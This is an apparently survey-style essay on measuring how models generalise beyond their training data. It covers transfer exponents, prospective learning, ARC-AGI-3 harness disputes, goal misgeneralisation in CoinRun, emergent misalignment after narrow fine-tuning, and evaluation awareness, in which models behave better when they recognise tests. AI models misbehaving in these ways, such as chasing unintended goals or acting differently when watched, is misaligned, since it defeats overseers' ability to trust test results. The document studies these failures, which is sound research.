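Geisa and colleagues introduce learning efficiency as a comparison of sample sizes, but they define it as a ratio of errors. The two measures are equal only if error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, an efficiency of 1.25 is equivalent to 56% more data.

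Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, work out how many examples from Q the data from P can replace. Let 𝓔_P(h) and 𝓔_Q(h) be the amounts by which model h's error exceeds the lowest error in the hypothesis class under P and under Q. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C and every h in the class,

$$\mathcal E_Q(h)^{\rho}\le C\,\mathcal E_P(h)$$

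The smallest such ρ is the most informative. For example, if C = 1 and a model has an excess error of 1% under P, its excess error under Q is at most 1% when ρ = 1, but could be as high as 10% when ρ = 2.

A threshold problem shows how an exponent of 2 can arise. The true threshold is at 0, and under Q the inputs are spread evenly around it. Under P, the density of inputs just above 0 is proportional to their distance from 0. Placing the threshold a small distance t above 0 then adds an error proportional to t under Q, but only to t² under P, because data from P contain few of the inputs needed to locate the threshold precisely. In the other direction, from Q to P, the exponent is 1. The discrepancy and other symmetric distances do not capture this asymmetry.

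When the labels contain no noise, n examples from P are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) examples from Q, ignoring constants, logarithms and the VC dimension. The number of P examples that one Q example replaces therefore depends on the sample size. With ρ = 2, 10,000 examples from P are worth about 100 from Q, a ratio of 100 to 1, and a million are worth about 1,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Noisier labels under P make its data even less useful. If P concentrates its inputs near the boundary, ρ can be below 1, and an example from P is then worth more than one from Q.

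The exponent can also give a much tighter bound on target error than the discrepancy does. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 under P and between 0 and 1 under Q, with the true threshold at 0.5. Comparing every possible threshold with the true one gives a discrepancy of 25 percentage points, which doesn't shrink with more data. But a threshold misplaced anywhere between 0 and 1 has only twice as much error under Q as under P, so ρ is 1, and enough data from P bring the target error down to zero.

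Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than training on the more informative of the two data sets and ignoring the other. A developer doesn't know which one is more informative, because that depends on ρ. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure avoids this problem by considering only models that are not clearly worse than the best one on the sample from Q, and choosing the one with the lowest error on the sample from P.

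A similar result applies when labels from P and Q have different prices. With a VC dimension of 10, no label noise and an exponent of 2, an excess error of 1% takes about 1,000 examples from Q or 100,000 from P, again ignoring constants. If each example costs 5 euros from Q and 1 cent from P, the data cost 5,000 euros from Q but only 1,000 from P. An excess error of 0.1% takes about 10,000 examples from Q or 10 million from P, and Q is then cheaper, at 50,000 euros against 100,000. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that buys labels from both sources in growing batches and uses unlabelled inputs from Q to decide when to stop. It spends little more than the cheaper source alone would have cost, up to logarithmic factors. They describe their procedures as theoretical.

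The exponent is finite only if the best model under P is also among the best under Q. In the example with thresholds at 0.6 and 0.8, the perfect model under P errs on 20% of inputs from Q, so no finite exponent exists. *Model Zoo* (2021) explains that data from P can then reduce the excess error only to that of P's best model, which is 20% here. The exponent also has to hold for every model in the class, so it may be much too pessimistic for the model that training returns.

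### Prospective learning

Both measures assume a single Q, but a deployed model may face data that keep changing. The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, conjectured that some sequences of tasks are learnable only if the learner anticipates change. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, turned this idea into a formal theory. At time t, the learner must return a whole sequence of predictors h, one for each future time s. Its score is the prospective risk, the expected long-run average of its future losses given the data z up to time t:

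$$R_t(h)=\mathbb E\Big[\limsup_{\tau\to\infty}\frac1\tau\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau}\ell\big(s,h_s(X_s),Y_s\big)\;\Big|\;z_{\le t}\Big]$$

Their simplest example with a changing distribution is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time on odd days and 80% on even days. Heads and tails are equally common overall, so a learner that must always make the same prediction is wrong half the time, however much data it has. A learner that uses the date can predict tails on odd days and heads on even days, and be wrong only 20% of the time. Past data don't help the first learner, but they give the second a learning efficiency of up to 2.5.

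Some changes are predictable only for a while. Suppose each day's result repeats the previous day's with probability 10%. The best forecast is wrong 10% of the time for tomorrow, 18% for the day after and about 45% for ten days ahead. The average error over an endless future tends to 50%, so even the best learner does no better than chance. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted loss. If each day counts 90% as much as the one before, the lowest achievable risk is 35.7%.

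The undiscounted score gives no weight to any finite period, which is a drawback in practice. A learner that guesses for its first million predictions and is then always right has the same prospective risk as one that is right from the start. Discounting solves this, but the developer has to choose the discount rate.

De Silva and colleagues prove that a version of empirical risk minimisation with time as an extra input approaches the lowest achievable prospective risk, under certain assumptions about how the data change. The method also learned changing tasks they built from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, on which ordinary training and several online and continual learning methods failed. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds a decision-tree version and preliminary results on foraging, where the learner acts as well as predicts. All of this depends on a past pattern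 continuing, so the learner could not anticipate a one-off change such as a hospital replacing its scanners without warning.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

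This directly answers the complaint about prior assumptions, since built-in knowledge counts against the system. But Chollet expresses these quantities in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, so researchers approximate the idea with benchmarks.

The latest version is ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded. It consists of puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for ARC Prize's own evaluations and 55 private games for a competition.

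The score divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model takes, then squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The choice of baseline can change the score considerably. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own paper, uses the upper median. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the upper-median player needs 14, a model that takes 28 scores 13% with the second-best baseline and 25% with the upper-median one.

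### The dispute over harnesses

Scores rose extremely fast in 2026, but they also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC Prize's | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
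| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The September scores may no longer be the highest, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

The argument began in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with two settings of its own API, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so those two scores may not come from the same set of games.

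Chollet replied that a harness should not be allowed if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the benchmark's format into it. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. A test with Duke University gives good evidence for excluding purpose-built harnesses. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

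In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning and compresses long conversations (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

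Chollet's distinction seems right. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, so 99.9% fairly describes what a customer can get from Astra with those settings. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same interface. As Constantin points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. Competition entries are different again because they have to run offline on a single GPU within nine hours, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains.

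Whichever harness is used, the score covers only part of Chollet's definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with "learning efficiency", but action efficiency counts only a model's actions within a game and leaves out the data it trained on beforehand, so it differs from the ratio that Geisa and colleagues define. New games limit how much that training can help, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

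A developer could measure how much practice on similar games improves a model's scores on the private games by training the same model with and without that practice and comparing the scores. For a large model this would be expensive, because it means repeating part of the training.

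## Evaluating general-purpose AI models for uses outside their tests

Most of the measures described so far need samples from P, from Q or from both. These are hard to get for large language models. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, and nobody can list in advance everything that Q will contain, because people use the same model for legal questions, school essays and computer code.

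### Why the earlier measures are hard to apply

Many companies disclose little about the vast data they use to train general-purpose models. Without examples from the training distribution P, an outsider can't compute importance weights, train reference models on the same data to measure effective robustness, or rule out benchmark contamination. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a training distribution fully observable only if a representative sample is available (*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*). For many large models, the public has at most summary statistics or an unrepresentative part of the data.

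Training also has several stages with different objectives. Pretraining lowers the log loss on a huge collection of text, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers to instructions, and later training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Each stage has its own distribution and loss, so one model has several generalisation errors. The log loss on new web pages doesn't measure how often the model gives a law firm correct advice.

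Users choose a language model's inputs and change their prompts as they learn what works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts the users' goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as parts of the model's evaluation distribution. Changing any of these can change the score on the same questions, as the ARC-AGI-3 results with different harnesses showed.

An agent's own actions also affect which inputs it meets next. If Q_h is the distribution of situations that model h gets itself into, its target error is R(h, Q_h), and a better model may face an easier distribution. Suppose a coding agent errs on 1% of steps while the program is in good order. After its first mistake it has to work on a broken program, where it errs on half of its steps and never recovers. A task of 50 steps then has on average 39.5 steps before or at the first mistake and 10.5 after it,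 so the error rate per step is

$$\frac{39.5\times 1\%+10.5\times 50\%}{50}\approx 11\%$$

A test on recorded sessions of skilled programmers, in which the program is nearly always in good order, would put the error near 1%.

### What "out of distribution" can still mean

People usually call an input out of distribution if the training distribution would practically never produce it. *Contextures* (2025) argues that for large pretrained models it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which the kinds of data stay the same and only their proportions change. The paper's reasons are that the pretraining set is so large that test samples are very unlikely to be missing from it, and that developers usually fine-tune on the new distribution.

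Importance weighting is difficult when a model's use includes inputs that are rare or absent in its training data. If a kind of question makes up one in ten million training documents and 1% of a company's use, its importance weight is 100,000, but a random sample of a million training documents would probably contain no examples of it. Some inputs can't be in the training data at all, such as questions about events that happened after training.

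Wang and colleagues define "out of distribution" separately for each training stage. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, and for the whole model if it is out of distribution for any stage that matters for the task. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely under the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on that request, it probably has the coding knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction, so further fine-tuning would help more than pretraining on more code. The definition is useful for diagnosing failures, but evaluators still have to choose a threshold for "unlikely", often without access to the training data.

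A third approach uses distance instead of probability. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used a numerical embedding to sort problems by how far their meaning was from a core set of training problems. It then tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five sets at increasing distances. Reinforcement learning improved results on the nearest set, but the gains shrank with distance and became losses on the farthest set. Each set had only 80 problems, so a single score has a margin of error of up to ±11 points. Another embedding could also sort the problems differently.

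Researchers can also look for the test items in known training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read pictures and text, estimated with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap with its pictures by no more than 5%. This is weaker evidence about closed models, whose makers may have used quite different data. The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch on data that lack some feature. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then added errors to the test stories. But the results may not hold for a model trained on the whole web.

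Under any of these definitions, success on one unfamiliar test set may be weak evidence of success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured performance on several such sets while they fine-tuned language models from the OLMo2 and OPT families. After they controlled for performance on the original task, performance on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. So anyone who claims that a model "generalises out of distribution" should name the test, the training data that lack its inputs, and the evidence that those inputs are absent.

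### Two methods that look alike on matched data

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data completely. They trained small Transformers to evaluate nested expressions in which only the last digit counts, so add(square(7), 4) is 3. Some used chain of thought, in which the network writes out every step and reads everything it has written so far. Others used a recursive method, in which the network opens a new context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. Both used the same 6-layer design with about 10.65 million parameters and trained on the same expressions.

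Both the recursive model and the chain-of-thought model became nearly perfect on new expressions from the same generator when given enough data, but the recursive model needed fewer training examples. Yang and colleagues then trained both models on expressions whose full solution took at most 595 tokens and tested them on 3,100 expressions with shorter and longer solutions.

| Length of the full solution | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
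|---|---|---|
| 298 to 595 tokens (as in training) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 595 to 744 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 744 to 893 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 893 to 1,190 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,785 to 2,975 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 2,975 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On solutions twice as long as those in training, chain of thought did little better than guessing a digit, which is right 10% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest solutions partly because some individual subproblems were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, its accuracy was 85.0%. Chain of thought also did worse on more deeply nested expressions, though the decline was more gradual.

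Part of the collapse may have occurred because the networks learn separate parameters for each position in the text, and the chain-of-thought network had no practice with positions far beyond 595. A further experiment avoids most of this problem by planting shortcuts. In one version the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with the result z. Squaring twice gives z⁴, and the training data always have Y = z − z⁴, so the answer is z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ ends in 1, Y is 2 and the answer is 3. Chain of thought can find the 3 in its earlier steps and copy it, but the recursive model's top level receives only the 1 and the 2. In the changed test, Y is random. If Y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3.

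The table gives accuracy on 300 matched and 300 changed expressions for each shortcut. In each pair, the recursive model comes first.

| Shortcut in the training data | Matched test | Changed test | Chain-of-thought answers that fit the shortcut, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the result of an inner calculation | 100% / 100% | 87.3% / 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Copy a number from a hidden step | 90.3% / 99.7% | 86.0% / 0.3% | 99.3% |
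| Add the first three inner results | 99.7% / 100% | 95.7% / 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Add the last three inner results | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Add the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 100% / 100% | 97.0% / 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Check if the answer's position is odd or even | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 9.7% | 90.3% |

In the second row, a developer who relied on the matched test would have chosen chain of thought, which then got almost everything wrong. The last column shows that most of the wrong answers came from the planted shortcut.

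The theory explains why the matched test can't detect this. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n training examples, and the correct rule has a description of L bits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\hat h,P)\le\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{n}$$

Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought network can imitate the recursive one, and that its description need only be longer by a constant factor. If L is 10,000 bits and the factor is 2, then with 450,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the bound rises from 1.5% to 3.1%. Reading the whole solution therefore adds little to the bound under P.

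But the shortest rule that fits the full solutions may be shorter than any rule that uses only the current subproblem. If so, it must fail on some subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise it would itself be a rule that uses only the subproblem, so it couldn't be shorter than all such rules.

These experiments prove that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how often it does. Yang and colleagues chose shortcuts that the recursive model couldn't see, and left out versions in which it could learn the shortcut from its own context or couldn't identify the right calculation. In ordinary tasks, the text outside a subproblem may contain information the model needs.

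### Goal misgeneralisation

A similar failure occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions bring a reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

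This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills under Q but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a different problem, since it lacks the skill. Testing on new levels from P can't reveal the wrong goal, because going to the end and getting the coin earn the same reward there.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of an agent's goal even after the coin has moved, since an agent running to the right will pass through many coins anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison, counting how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed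 the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they didn't ignore it completely.

Varying the training levels helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random in the rightmost fifth of the level, and those agents learned to find it anywhere. So the training data didn't have to cover every position, but they had to include levels where an agent running to the end would miss the coin. Developers can include such levels only if they anticipate that the coin's position might change.

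Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a possible reason why training favours the wrong goal. They use a result from Bayesian statistics that compares a simple solution U with a more complex solution V after n examples:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(U)}{\Pr(V)}\approx n\,(\ell_V-\ell_U)+(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\ln n$$

ℓ is a solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. If V's loss is 0.001 lower and its complexity is 100 higher, the simple solution remains more probable until n reaches about 1.4 million. If the losses are equal, as with the two goals in CoinRun, the first term is zero and more data from P only make the simpler solution more probable. The formula applies to Bayesian inference with log loss, so it is only an analogy for networks trained by gradient descent or by rewards.

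### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation, an effect they named emergent misalignment. A held-out test from the fine-tuning data would miss this effect because it would contain only coding tasks, which the model would pass by writing insecure code.

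Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the original model's internal activations predict where the harmful answers will appear. They studied 12 combinations of a model and a fine-tuning data set. The six open models had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the four data sets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The steps were as follows:

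1. Run the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and average its activations in a middle layer.
2. Run it on 822 other prompts, and measure how far each prompt's activations are from that average.
3. Fine-tune the model, and have GPT-5.4 rate its answers to the 822 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).
4. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into groups of up to 20, and compare each group's distance with its average rating.

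The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data led to more harmful answers. Format mattered as well as subject, since switching the same content between advice and code lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

The correlation is between groups of prompts, and averaging 20 ratings removes most of the noise. If the relation is linear and the noise is normal, a correlation of only −0.23 between single prompts and their ratings would produce −0.73 between groups. A developer can therefore use distance to decide which kinds of prompt to test first, but it is a weak guide to any one answer. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers gave similar results. GPT-5.4's ratings of 200 answers correlated at 0.60 with human ratings.

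Distance failed to predict the ratings after small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to the end, the ratings changed a lot, but their correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction in the activations that they fitted to earlier ratings did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But a developer can fit this direction only after testing the fine-tuned model on hundreds of prompts.

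They take their results as evidence against the popular explanation that the model acquires a general "evil persona". When they instead instructed four original models to act evil, distance and ratings had an average correlation of only −0.08. The correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, however, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the average suggests. They studied only supervised fine-tuning, and the pattern may differ after reinforcement learning.

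### When a model can tell tests from use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from use can behave differently in each, and its test score then describes only its behaviour in tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive. For example, a model may have learned to be careful with tidy, exam-like prompts because its training rewarded caution on them.

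Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the sessions it classifies as tests and in 10% of the others. It recognises 80% of real tests and mistakes 5% of ordinary use for a test. The rates of misbehaviour are then

$$\text{in tests: }0.8\times 0.1\%+0.2\times 10\%=2.1\%,\qquad\text{in use: }0.05\times 0.1\%+0.95\times 10\%=9.5\%$$

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.1% more precisely.

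Making tests resemble real use limits how far the rates in the two settings can differ, because the difference can't exceed the total variation distance between test sessions and real ones. But evaluators have to estimate that distance with their own classifier, and the model being tested may detect clues that the classifier misses.

Training against a test can make the problem worse, because a model can improve its score either by behaving better everywhere or by recognising the test more often. In their experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, rejected training methods that increased evaluation awareness. That check depends on being able to measure awareness, and a model may recognise a test without showing it in its answers.

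### Tests drawn from real usage

Test prompts taken from real users have the typing errors, odd formats and mixed topics that written benchmarks often lack. To test for emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues used prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models. The earlier test had only eight questions. On the Arena prompts, four models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 27.7 out of 100 for harmfulness, although the prompts were unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

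That average comes from 2,000 randomly sampled prompts. The main analysis uses only the 822 for which a harmful answer is plausible, judged by whether another model, instructed to be evil, had given one. Filtering makes a test more sensitive, but the result no longer measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. A model that misbehaves on 10% of the 822 prompts and none of the others has a rate of 4.1% over all 2,000.

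People who visit a site to compare chatbots probably ask different things from a bank's customers, so the bank would need a sample of its own conversations. But its customers wrote those prompts for an older model. If the new model can carry out longer tasks, users will start giving it longer tasks than those in the old records. The bank also can't tell from recorded prompts how a conversation would have continued after a different answer.

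Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. A model with no failures on 822 independent prompts may still fail on up to 0.36% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean as many as 3,600 failures a day.

### Tests that keep the mechanism and change the scenario

Evaluators can also write new tests for a known failure. Chen and colleagues did this to test whether AI agents can discover training methods that make other models safer. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agents never saw the test examples and didn't know there was another, held-out benchmark.

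Each held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the others but come from a different distribution.

| Failure | Benchmarks used for improvement | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | Text-adventure games and a test of harmful subgoals | Other games from the same collection |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | Answers and claims checked against documents | Edited summaries from another data set |
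| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Text tasks and attacks from an online game | An agent that uses tools |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | Three kinds of disguise | An unseen kind of disguise |

For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the known benchmarks also improved the held-out score. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose between the leading methods, which meant those scores were no longer unbiased estimates for the chosen methods. So they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns with the model under test. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

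This is good evidence that the improvements weren't limited to the original test questions, but it doesn't cover other mechanisms. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it was told to, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. They deliberately kept their held-out tests within one mechanism. In Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so if it tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, it would write fewer hard cases and report fewer failures.

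The training may also have harmed the ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if training had no effect and the cases were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand.

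They didn't test whether the improvements survive further training, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so short tests can't reveal them. The ten failures also aren't a random sample of everything that can go wrong, so an Aligned-PAC guarantee wouldn't apply to other failures. There is no benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed, and a new scenario for a known mechanism won't necessarily expose it.
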